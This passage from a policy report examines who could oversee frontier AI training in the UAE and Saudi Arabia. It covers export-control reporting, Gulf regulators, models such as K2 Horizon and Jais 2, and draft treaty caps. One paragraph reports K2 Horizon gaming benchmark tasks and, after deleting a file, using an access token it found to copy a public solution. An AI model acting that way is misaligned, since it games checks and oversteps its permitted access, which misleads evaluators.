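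The lower threshold would produce more reports, but perhaps still a manageable number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects about twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Experiments and partial runs would add to the total.

A third remedy is to count how many chips a customer has at once, as the November rule does for restricted customers. A run of 1.2x10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 40,000 H100s. A Chinese developer that stayed at 750 chips in each data center would need more than 50 data centers, and the rule would still add together the chips in "linked data centers" that share work as a unified whole. Using the sites in sequence would not help, because fewer sites at a time would mean more chips at each. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up sites.

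A single operator may still not know that its data center is linked to a competitor's. It could look for steady, heavy traffic to another site, but a developer that moved one file every 27 days would produce no such pattern. Only someone who saw all three contracts could calculate their combined size.

That is why covering foreign-owned providers matters so much. If a scheme covered only two of the three companies, the regulator would see 8x10^25 FLOP and conclude that the run was below the threshold. A duty limited to US cloud companies would leave out the third company, but a duty attached to US-designed chips, as in the November rule, would include it if it used those chips. Egan and Heim recognised this gap in 2023 and urged the United States to seek similar rules in other countries.

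### Privacy and trade objections

Customers may reasonably object to telling a foreign government what they are building. Even a short report that a company will train a 10^26 FLOP model from March to May could help a competitor. The provider might be that competitor, since Google and Microsoft both rent out chips and develop models.

The provider already knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A report limited to those figures, the dates and the customer's identity would not reveal training data or model weights. The January 2024 proposal covered more than that, including how customers protect their models. The US government could also restrict which agencies see the reports, although foreign customers would have to trust it to maintain that restriction.

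The number of customers affected depends on the purpose of the checks. The January 2024 proposal covered every foreign account because a hacker may need only one server. A scheme for frontier training could check only the few customers with thousands of chips. This is a good reason to keep the two purposes in separate rules.

Cloud companies complain, more practically, that they may not be able to find out what the law expects them to know. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to ask about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the answers. The 90-day transition leaves little time to renegotiate a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The problem should shrink as companies write disclosure duties into new contracts, and a 20,000-chip rental is large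 enough for both sides to negotiate such terms.

The main trade objection is that customers will leave American providers. Under the January 2024 proposal, the Singaporean developer could have avoided a report by renting the same Nvidia chips from a Korean company. The November rule closes that option because all providers with covered chips have the same duties. It might encourage some customers to choose Chinese chips, but these are still a poor substitute in frontier training. A customer with nothing to hide would probably rather be reported than use slower chips, but it might well leave if it needed a license, which can take months to obtain.

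Host governments may object even if the customers do not. Saudi Arabia's draft law, for example, would let only the home state of some foreign customers demand their data. Washington would have a stronger case for general reporting if it shared the reports with the host government, which usually knows no more than Washington about what is being trained on its territory.

Restrictions on US cloud companies abroad could weaken oversight that relies on providers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by Trump about limiting US companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow. If American operators withdrew and local companies took over their sites, Washington would lose the providers it can most easily order to report or suspend a customer. It would have to rely on the chips and on a rule whose legal basis the courts have not yet tested.

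## The authorities that would oversee frontier training in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Where US rules do not apply, oversight of training in the Gulf falls to the host governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can both send officials into a data center or cut its power. But neither appears to have a binding AI law that covers training, or a public body that has shown it can test a frontier model. In both countries, officials who would supervise the main domestic developer also help run it. Saudi Arabia is closer to having binding rules, because a draft policy would require companies to submit safety tests before releasing a high-risk system.

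### A test of regulatory capacity

A regulator needs five things to oversee a frontier training run without relying on another government or on the developer's goodwill.

An authority overseeing frontier training needs the legal power to demand information from developers, such as their planned compute and the results of their own tests, and to punish a refusal. It also needs staff who can evaluate a frontier model. Evaluators have to get the model's best performance on dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and then judge whether its answers would work in practice.

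Developers must have a duty to report serious incidents by a deadline, because the regulator might otherwise learn of them from the press. The regulator must be able to stop a run within days, since Stargate UAE's first phase could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13. And it must be independent enough to use these powers when the developer or its owners object. How independent it is depends on who is training the model:

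| Part of the test | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information | No published power over AI developers | Only in a draft, for high-risk systems |
| Staff able to evaluate a frontier model | AI researchers at state-backed institutes, but no known government testing team | AI engineers in government, but no known testing team |
| Duty to report incidents | No published duty specific to AI | Only in the draft, through periodic reports |
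| Power to stop a run | Yes in practice, but no published procedure | Yes in practice; the draft would add suspension orders |
| Independence from a US developer | Partial, because an Abu Dhabi fund backs OpenAI | Partial, because Humain is xAI's partner |
| Independence from a foreign customer | Fairly high, though state-backed companies want the rent | Fairly high, with the same reservation |
| Independence from the host's own developer | Very low for G42 | Very low for Humain |

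### The UAE's new AI authority

On June 14, 2026, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, approved a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* explains that the authority takes over the office of the AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, who will chair the new body. The authority also absorbs the UAE Data Office and the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator.

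The authority's published mandate is mainly about the government's own use of AI. The authority will write the national strategy, manage government data, set standards and check that federal bodies comply. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) also describes a body meant to improve digital government and streamline services. Mondaq warns companies not to assume that the authority can already regulate them. Officials have not published the legal instrument that would settle whether it can.

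The authority is also supposed to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP, which gives it a reason not to delay a large data center. In April 2026, the Cabinet set a target to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The government will therefore be a major customer of the companies it might want to supervise.

The authority could still have some influence as a customer. It could forbid ministries to use a model until the developer had submitted test results, and OpenAI might well agree because it wants Emirati government customers. But this requirement would not apply to a model that a developer kept for internal use.

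### Binding law and guidance in the UAE

The UAE has no general AI law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Its Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence covers safety and human oversight, but Mondaq describes it as non-binding. An AI ethics document from the UAE Government sets out principles and guidelines on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. These principles and guidelines mostly concern the treatment of people affected by an AI system and have little to do with whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack.

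The binding rules cover related matters such as cybercrime, personal data, banking and health care. A health regulator could ask a hospital about its diagnostic software but would have no obvious reason to ask OpenAI about a training run.

The UAE's data protection law took effect in January 2022, but more than four years later the government had still not issued the implementing regulations. If the UAE passed an AI law in 2027 and took as long to issue its regulations, Stargate's full gigawatt could be running for years before anyone could enforce the law.

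### Abu Dhabi's council and the Cyber Security Council

The federal authority may matter less for Stargate than the government of Abu Dhabi, where the site is. The emirate has had its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council since 2024. The council makes policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, so its main work is to help the industry grow. No published rule appears to let it demand a developer's test results or suspend a training run. It may not need such a rule for G42, because Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls the company, also chairs the council.

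The federal Cyber Security Council, which Mohamed Al Kuwaiti leads, is better suited to some of the risks. It could help protect a model's weights from theft, or respond if a model attacked other computers. But officials do not learn what a model can do from checking a data center's networks and locks.

No law school appears to have an official role in advising these bodies on frontier training. The most visible recent advice on lawmaking came from companies. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) reports that the Cabinet's General Secretariat wrote a paper on AI-assisted regulation with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a G42 company. The paper describes a live digital model of the country's regulatory system that would monitor changes, simulate their effects and propose amendments to laws. If Presight also supplied the software, the government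 might use a G42 company's product to draft rules that apply to G42.

The UAE has people who could staff a testing team. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Technology Innovation Institute, both in Abu Dhabi, employ researchers who build large models. These researchers could evaluate an OpenAI model with some detachment but would need outside help to evaluate their own models.

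### What the Saudi authorities can do today

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) has a broader formal role than any of the Emirati bodies. A Cabinet resolution of December 2019 made it the main authority for data and AI. Mondaq's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework Means For Organisations* lists its responsibilities as regulation, development, oversight and coordination, so the same body promotes AI and supervises it. SDAIA also has technical experience, having developed the Arabic language model ALLaM before Humain took it over.

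Most of what SDAIA has published so far is guidance. Its AI Ethics Principles describe it as the "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority", according to Morrison Foerster, but the principles are not binding, and only organizations that adopt them must appoint people to ethics roles. Its guideline on generative AI is not binding either. CMS found no AI-specific law in Saudi Arabia and no announced legislative process to enact one.

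In 2026, SDAIA also published a National AI Risk Management Framework for government and private organizations. The framework covers large language models and sets out a repeated process in which developers describe a system, identify and treat its risks, and monitor the results. It notes that large models can show unexpected abilities and that no single test covers every situation.

But the framework sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models, and organizations write their own policies to suit their tolerance for risk. A developer could follow every step and still decide that a dangerous model was acceptable.

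Mondaq dates the framework to April, while Arab News' *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* dates its launch to July. SDAIA later presented the method to more than 150 specialists from 45 organizations. This should help Saudi companies manage ordinary AI risks, but it does not train anyone to evaluate frontier models.

The communications regulator, CST, oversees cloud services, so it would be the natural body to ask Humain or Nebius how many chips a customer uses. It has apparently not required reports on large training runs. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) is guidance and is not yet final.

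### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy, which was open for comment from April 3 to May 3, 2026, could change the Saudi position considerably. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible Artificial* (2026), the policy would classify AI systems as critical, high, limited or minimal risk. It would ban the release of critical-risk systems and let companies release a high-risk system only after SDAIA had accredited its safety reports and technical test results.

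SDAIA could also order the suspension of critical and high-risk systems and take measures against companies that disobeyed. Compliance would become compulsory first for large companies and organizations in high-risk sectors.

Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible Artificial* (2026) describes a further duty to submit periodic safety reports on high-risk systems that include any incidents and the company's response. Access Partnership, a consultancy, adds that some AI applications would need registration and that high-risk systems would face audits.

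On paper, SDAIA would then have stronger powers over a model's release than California, New York or Illinois, where no official can block a release on safety grounds.

The draft would be less useful for overseeing training, because its main check comes at release. It covers anyone who develops AI applications in Saudi Arabia, so SDAIA might be able to suspend a system still in development. But Digital Policy Alert mentions neither a compute threshold nor a duty to report a training run before it starts. The risk levels also seem to suit systems with a known purpose, such as software that screens hospital patients. A frontier model in training has no single purpose, and SDAIA would have to choose the model's risk level before anyone had tested it.

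Periodic reports could have the same weakness as the American states' quarterly summaries, because xAI might start and finish a large training run at its planned Saudi site between two reports.

It is also unclear whether the policy would apply to xAI. The chips would be in Saudi Arabia, but the engineers might direct the training run from California, so xAI could argue that it was not developing the model in the kingdom. If the site became a hub under the draft Global AI Hub Law, foreign law might apply there instead.

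The policy was apparently not final in early September. OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, appears to describe the same document and lists it as binding but "Proposed or under development". According to the entry, supporting regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable over time. SDAIA would therefore still have a lot to write after the government approved the policy.

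### Who regulates G42 and Humain

Sheikh Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and also controls G42. If a test showed that a new G42 model could help someone design a pathogen, he would have good reason to stop the work as adviser, but reason to continue it as the person who controls the company. No published rule appears to require him to leave the decision to someone else.

Al Olama's federal authority is more separate from G42, since he has no reported role in the company. But to suspend a G42 training run, he would have to overrule the president's brother, which he seems very unlikely to do without the president's support.

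The overlap in Saudi Arabia is easier to document. HUMAIN listed twelve directors in November 2025, and eleven of them held posts in the government, the Public Investment Fund or companies that the state controls. The exception was Raghu Raghuram, a former chief executive of the US software company VMware. Three of the directors also lead the bodies that would oversee Humain:

| Person | Role at Humain | Role in oversight |
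|---|---|---|
| Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Chairman | Prime minister and chairman of SDAIA's board |
| Abdullah Alghamdi | Director | President of SDAIA |
| Abdullah Alswaha | Director | Communications minister and chairman of CST's board |

The source for the Crown Prince's role at SDAIA is Okaz's *رئيس «سدايا»: «2026 عام الذكاء الاصطناعي» يعكس رؤية ولي العهد* ("SDAIA's president: '2026, Year of AI' reflects the Crown Prince's vision"), and the source for Alswaha's role at CST is CST's *Our Board Members*.

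Under the draft policy, Alghamdi's agency, SDAIA, would decide whether to accredit Humain's safety tests while he sat on Humain's board. If SDAIA refused and Humain appealed to someone more senior, the Crown Prince would chair both sides of the dispute. Alghamdi could withdraw from such decisions, but his deputies would still work for him and the Crown Prince.

The list of directors includes no cybersecurity official, so the National Cybersecurity Authority might be a more independent supervisor than SDAIA or CST. It would still face the same pressure from the top of the government.

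The one advantage of these overlaps is that Alghamdi could learn about a planned training run at a Humain board meeting, long before any law required the company to report it. But outsiders would not know what he had learned or whether he had objected.

Neither government owns the US developers, so supervising them should be easier than supervising state-owned companies, but suspending their training would still hurt Saudi and Emirati business interests. If SDAIA suspended a run at xAI's planned site, Humain's largest known project would stand idle. If Abu Dhabi suspended training by OpenAI, it would upset a company that is G42's main customer and in which the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested. A Singaporean company renting a few thousand chips would have the least protection from either regulator, but would also be the least likely to train at the frontier.

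### International safety bodies

Neither country appears to have an AI safety institute or to have joined the institutes' international network. Membership could help a new Emirati or Saudi team learn how to evaluate models, because the institutes test models together and compare their methods.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia each nominated an expert to the advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report, which independent researchers, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published in January 2025. Saudi Arabia's nominee came from SDAIA. Panel members comment on the report's account of the evidence, which keeps their governments informed, but they do not test models or inspect developers.

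Saudi Arabia has also joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperates on AI policy and research. It was the first Arab country to do so, according to Alghamdi, quoted in Okaz. UNESCO sponsors the International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the center's statute in August. The center could eventually train evaluators, but it has not announced plans to test frontier models.

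### The case for the Gulf regulators

Centralized governments can act quickly. The UAE merged three bodies into its new AI authority with a single decision, while the US Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier training. Sheikh Tahnoun could probably stop a G42 training run with a phone call, whereas a US agency might have to defend its order in court while the training continued. This speed is an advantage when a run lasts a few weeks, but he could let the run resume just as quickly, without having to explain why.

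Both countries have also built respected regulators in other technical fields. The UAE set up a nuclear regulator in 2009 and hired a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lead it. The company it regulated was state-owned, as in AI. Even so, the first reactor at the Barakah plant started in 2020, about three years late, partly because the operator's staff needed more time to prepare.

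That example shows a Gulf state can buy expertise and accept delays to an important national project. But the nuclear regulator had a detailed law, decades of agreed safety standards and regular reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an AI regulator would begin with none of these. The UAE also needed foreign confidence to get its reactors built, whereas it has already secured a license exemption for its chips without safety tests.

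Saudi Arabia's drug regulator has the World Health Organization's highest maturity rating and reviews products before sale, much as SDAIA would review high-risk AI. It is a weaker precedent for SDAIA's independence, because many of the medicines it reviews come from foreign companies, in which its officials have no stake.

The best argument for the Gulf regulators is that the United States has no binding federal law on frontier training either. The US federal government does little better than the UAE on three of the five parts of the test: demanding information, requiring incident reports and stopping a training run.

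The United States does better on the other two. A government team tests frontier models, though only when developers agree, and federal officials do not run OpenAI or Anthropic. American officials can also have conflicts of interest, as the dispute over Sheikh Tahnoun's investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company shows, but no US regulator chairs a company whose safety tests they would have to approve. The Gulf and the United States therefore both lack a binding law, while the lack of testers and the overlap between regulator and developer are more specific to the Gulf.

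### Signs that capacity is growing

The legal instrument for the UAE's new authority may provide the earliest evidence of whether the country will have a real supervisor. It would have one if the instrument lets the authority demand documents from private companies and fine those that refuse. If the instrument covers only federal ministries, little will have changed for Stargate.

Saudi Arabia's final Responsible AI Policy would be much more useful if it applied to training and internal use as well as release. With a compute threshold, developers would know when their duties began, and requiring incident reports within a few days would be better than requiring periodic summaries.

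An authority's technical capacity is harder to judge from a law. A published evaluation of a frontier model would be good evidence of it, especially if an established safety institute took part and could confirm the results. Hiring experienced evaluators from abroad would also be encouraging, and the UAE's nuclear regulator shows that the Gulf can attract foreign experts.

The regulators would be more independent if Alghamdi and Alswaha left Humain's board, or if Abu Dhabi gave the supervision of G42 to a body that Sheikh Tahnoun does not chair. The most convincing evidence would be a regulator delaying a model from G42 or Humain, publishing its reasons and prevailing. Another charter or strategy would be much weaker evidence, since both countries already have several.

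## G42, Falcon, K2 and Humain: could host-country developers reach the frontier?

If a Gulf developer trained a frontier model at home, the host's regulators would have little independence from it, and foreign governments would have few ways to intervene. No Gulf developer seems close to doing this yet. The largest Gulf training run with published figures took about a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. G42 may soon have enough chips to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, but it would have to withhold them from paying customers for months, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger.

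### What they have trained

The strongest Gulf model comes from a university. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, released six K2 Horizon models on September 3, 2026, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion weights but uses only about 24 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The institute says in its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), that it trained this model from scratch on 17 trillion tokens.

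G42's main model family is Jais, which specializes in Arabic. The university, the G42 company Inception and the US chip company Cerebras developed the newest version together. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, 624 billion of them Arabic. The developers trained it from scratch on up to 64 Cerebras machines, in two clusters that Cerebras built with G42. Both clusters are in California, so this Emirati model was trained within reach of US territorial authority.

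The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, has recently concentrated on small ones. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes a model with 7.6 billion weights, built on TII's earlier Falcon-H1. In TII's tests with large batches of requests, it produced text 20% to 100% faster than a similar model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This speed is useful for reasoning with less compute, but Falcon-H1R is not an attempt at a frontier model.

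Humain's best-documented model is ALLaM 34B, the version of SDAIA's ALLaM model used in Humain's chat service. Some earlier ALLaM models started from Meta's open Llama 2, but it is unclear whether ALLaM 34B did.

| Model | Size | Training tokens | Training compute | Starting point | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon, largest (2026) | 375 billion weights, 24 billion active | 17 trillion | 2.4x10^24 FLOP | From scratch | 31 on a general index; median for similar open models 18 |
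| Jais 2, largest (2026) | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 9x10^23 FLOP | From scratch | Developers' own results on Arabic benchmarks |
| Falcon-H1R (2026) | 7.6 billion | Unclear | Under 10^24 FLOP if it saw 20 trillion tokens | TII's Falcon-H1 | TII's own results |
| ALLaM 34B (2025) | 34 billion | Unclear | 4x10^24 FLOP if it saw 20 trillion tokens | Unclear | 23 prompts, scored by AI models |

All the compute figures are estimates. The usual formula is 6 x weights x training tokens, because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and four more when the chips calculate the corrections. For a mixture of experts, only the active weights count. The sum for the largest K2 Horizon model is:

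6 x 23.6x10^9 x 17.0x10^12 = about 2.4x10^24 FLOP

This figure leaves out experiments, reinforcement learning and the final fine-tuning, as well as the compute that other AI models used to generate about 10 trillion of the training tokens. If Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of the models the institute used, had generated all of those tokens at two operations per weight for each token, it would have added about 6x10^23 FLOP, or a quarter of the figure.

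The institute has trained a larger model by this measure. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token and whose main training phase used 12.25 trillion tokens. That comes to about 5x10^24 FLOP, twice as much as K2 Horizon's flagship.

### The gap to the frontier

Grok 4 was trained with an estimated 5x10^26 FLOP, about 100 times the compute of K2-V2, 200 times that of the largest K2 Horizon model and more than 500 times that of Jais 2. If the largest training run grew fivefold in the following year, it now uses about 500 times the compute of K2-V2 and 1,000 times that of the largest K2 Horizon model. None of these Gulf models reaches even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

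The gap used to be much smaller. TII's Falcon 180B, from 2023, had 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8x10^24 FLOP. That was roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The Gulf's largest known training runs have barely grown since then, while those of the US developers have grown at least 25-fold.

The gap in ability is smaller than the gap in compute. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that on launch day the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 47 points on its general index, 30 more than its predecessor. The predecessor was presumably K2-V2 or a model based on it, so the institute made this gain with half the training compute.

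The more recent score of 31 in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* ("Analysis of the intelligence, performance and price of K2 Horizon 375B A23B"). Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so the fall from 47 to 31 probably reflects harder tests.

In the institute's own comparisons, K2 Horizon comes fairly close to frontier models on routine computer work but is far behind on expert reasoning. It completed 70% of the practical computer tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 80% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the institute asked models to find known errors in 200 mathematics papers, K2 Horizon found 36% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77%. Astra had an advantage, though, because it reported more suspected errors per paper and the scoring did not penalize false alarms.

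There is much less evidence for ALLaM 34B. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) submitted 23 prompts to Humain's chat service five times each and had three AI models score the answers. He considers the model robust and ready for practical use, but a test this small cannot show how far the model is from the frontier.

### Chips for G42 or for its tenants

The 35,000 GB300s that the US government approved for G42 in 2025 could in principle supply the training compute for K2 Horizon's flagship model in 22 hours. A model of that size could not make full use of so many chips, but the comparison shows how much computing power G42 may soon have. The same chips would need about six months to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

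Matching the 2026 frontier would be harder. A run of 2.5x10^27 FLOP would need about 120,000 GB300s running for nine months, which is more than the 100,000 a year that G42 reportedly expected to receive. G42 would also need chips for experiments.

To train a frontier model on those chips, G42 would have to turn away paying customers who could rent them for most of a year, or persuade the US companies that share the reported chip deal to give up capacity they want for themselves.

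The July export rule names neither the university nor TII, and it is unclear whether they count as government agencies, so they might need their own approval or have to rent from G42. The institute trained K2 Horizon on Nvidia H200 chips in a cluster it shares with other users.

Cheap electricity would make little difference to host-country developers, because power is a small part of a training run's cost. The Emirati and Saudi states are spending much more on data centers than a run like Grok 4's costs, so money is not the main obstacle.

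### Staff, data and algorithms

Experienced staff may be harder to obtain than chips. During K2 Horizon's training, the model's prediction errors sometimes jumped, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved version. They went back past the latest saved version 40 times. In one stretch, training resumed from the same saved version more than 40 times before the engineers went back further and got past the problem. A larger run has more chips that can fail, and each lost hour costs more.

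The team's software would probably also need changes for a frontier run. It divides one copy of the model among all the chips in the cluster, so the chips constantly exchange weights as well as corrections to them. This works inside one fast network but would be slow between buildings.

The university can recruit abroad, and the institute already has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris. The Silicon Valley laboratory might also give American authorities a legal connection to the institute that they would not have to a developer operating only in the UAE.

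Data is less of a barrier than it first appears. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 training tokens per weight. At 5x10^26 FLOP, a model would have about 2 trillion weights and need 41 trillion tokens, roughly twice the 22 trillion that the institute prepared for four of its smaller K2 Horizon models. Arabic text is much scarcer. The Jais developers relaxed their filters to keep more of it and still had only 624 billion tokens, so a frontier model from the Gulf would be trained mostly on English text and text generated by other models.

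The institute does not check most of that machine-written text. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict filters would make the data less diverse. This seems to have worked at K2 Horizon's scale. Whether it would work at 200 times the compute is uncertain, because the best choices change with model size. The institute forecast that the data mixture that did best in its experiments with 1.5-billion-weight models would be the worst of three for a 32-billion-weight model.

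Better algorithms could reduce the compute that a Gulf developer needs, but they do not help it catch up if every other developer can use them too. One K2 Horizon model combines a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, with a mixture-of-experts design that activates fewer than 5 billion of its 36 billion weights. At the end of its main training phase, it scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points below a conventional 32-billion-weight model on four benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute. Much of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which other developers already use, and the institute has published the methods behind the rest.

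### Starting from someone else's model

A Gulf developer could also download a strong open model and continue training it. In the test on mathematics papers, two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, found 52% and 49% of the errors, well above K2 Horizon's 36%. G42 could therefore have a better base model in a day than any the region has trained, without paying to train it.

This approach would not put G42 ahead of the best closed models, and it creates political problems. G42 has promised Washington to keep its distance from Chinese technology, and the Emirati government wants models it can call its own. The first K2 Think, a reasoning model the university released in 2025, was based on an Alibaba model. In WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026), the university calls the model's successor, which uses K2-V2, the country's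 first "fully sovereign" reasoning model.

Open models also make training compute a less reliable warning sign. A regulator that looked only at G42's own training might see a run of 10^24 FLOP and miss the much larger run that produced the model G42 started from.

### Hosts and investors, or developers

Jesse Marks's *The Landlord Question* treats Saudi Arabia as a landlord, and Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, mostly describes what the company's chips will do for customers. The UAE is an investor as well as a host. A frontier model from G42 would compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are G42's tenants or possible tenants and have Emirati shareholders.

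Eric Xing, the university's president and the institute's founder, wants the country to develop models as well. At the launch of K2 Horizon, he said that progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API", the interface through which developers sell access to their models. Mohammed Soliman forecasts that the Gulf will become the third major center of computing, which also suggests that the region could support a large developer. However, a country can have many chips and still rent out nearly all of them.

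For the next year or two, Marks and Amin's view fits the evidence better. The Gulf states could have afforded a 10^26 FLOP training run some time ago, and none appears to have tried one. Xing's argument becomes more convincing if access to foreign models seems unreliable. A few more episodes like Anthropic's shutdown of two models over US export rules might persuade Abu Dhabi to pay for its own frontier model, even if buying access were cheaper.

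The clearest sign of a change would be G42 assigning tens of thousands of chips to one model for several months. US officials might notice this through the monitoring system G42 is developing for them. But if the company stayed out of the American and European markets, most frontier AI laws would not apply to it in practice.

### What G42 and TII promised in Seoul

G42 and TII were the only Middle Eastern organizations among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set limits on severe risks, assess its models against those limits, and publish its safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

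G42 kept that promise, but TII apparently did not. METR, a US research organization that tests frontier models, lists twelve published frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including G42's but none from TII. The lack of a framework matters little while TII makes models with 7 billion weights, but it would matter if the institute returned to large ones.

Neither the university nor Humain signed the Seoul commitments, so the Gulf's most capable developer has made no such promise. G42 did sign, but its promise may not cover the university's models, even those G42 helps launch, such as the second K2 Think.

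G42's framework sets "frontier capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. On its website, G42 lists thresholds for help with developing biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks, and describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions. But its press release lists autonomous decision-making among the risks the thresholds already cover. This ambiguity matters after the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems.

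In its framework, G42 promises evaluations throughout a model's life, internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 says it will add safeguards, change the system's behavior or limit deployment. These measures come mostly after training, and the announcement does not mention stopping a training run, although the Seoul commitments also cover development.

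METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, advised G42 on the framework. Advising on the framework does not verify that G42 follows it, and the people who apply it work for the company. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, names four members of G42's governance board: the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. They would have little power to stop a model that Sheikh Tahnoun backed. External reviews could give them some support, especially if G42 named the reviewers and published their findings.

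### Safety tests of later models

Jais 2 is the natural test of G42's promises because a G42 company helped develop it after G42's framework came out. *Jais 2* includes a chapter on safety, with sections on data preparation, fine-tuning and prompting. Its table of contents lists no tests for biological or offensive cyber abilities, the two areas where G42's framework sets thresholds. The model is unlikely to be dangerous in either area given its size, but publishing such tests would have shown that G42 applies its framework in practice.

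The university has published more, although it made no Seoul commitment. *K2-V2* contains a chapter on safety evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. *K2-Horizon* has separate safety evaluations for chat and for agents, which act on a computer by themselves.

The institute also checked how K2 Horizon had passed its Terminal-Bench tasks. An AI judge found that 24 of the 500 successful attempts had exploited a flaw in the test. In one of them, the model accidentally deleted a file it was supposed to recover. It then noticed an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, found the task's solution in a public repository and used it to restore the data. This misconduct is minor, but the model was trained with only a quarter of the compute set as the EU's threshold and a fortieth of the American states' threshold.

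Outsiders can examine K2 Horizon much more thoroughly than any closed frontier model. The institute released the final weights, training data, code, logs and 380 intermediate versions of its six models. A safety institute could test the models without permission, and anyone can use the logs to check the estimate of training compute. But nobody can withdraw the weights once others have copied them. If a later test found a serious danger, limiting deployment, one of the main responses in G42's framework, would no longer work.

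## Draft international limits on training and what they ask of host countries

G42's promises in Seoul bind only G42, whereas an international limit on training would commit governments to cap, license or pause training above a set scale, wherever the chips are. No such agreement exists, but researchers have proposed several in detail. They disagree about who should be responsible for a data center in one country that is run by companies from another.

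One example is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati company owns and American companies operate. Its customers are OpenAI, a developer from Singapore and an Emirati developer. With 500,000 GB300s at 35% utilization, it performs about 4.4x10^20 FLOP per second.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with the strictest limit. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, fear that an AI far smarter than people at every mental task would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Readers who find that unlikely will think the cap far too low. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to agree to it.

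The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and developers may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to continue training a model that predates the treaty. The Abu Dhabi cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in 23 seconds and 10^24 in 38 minutes.

The cap would end frontier training and would also stop the Gulf's own developers from training models as large as some they have already trained. The largest K2 Horizon model used an estimated 2.4 times the permitted compute, and K2-V2 used about five times. Jais 2, at roughly 9x10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

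#### Who declares the cluster

Each state that joins the draft agreement must declare every group of chips in its jurisdiction with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Measured by speed, seven GB300s exceed that threshold. If the UAE joined, it would have to submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days after that. The Emirati company could keep its chips, but the technical body would have to approve any transfer.

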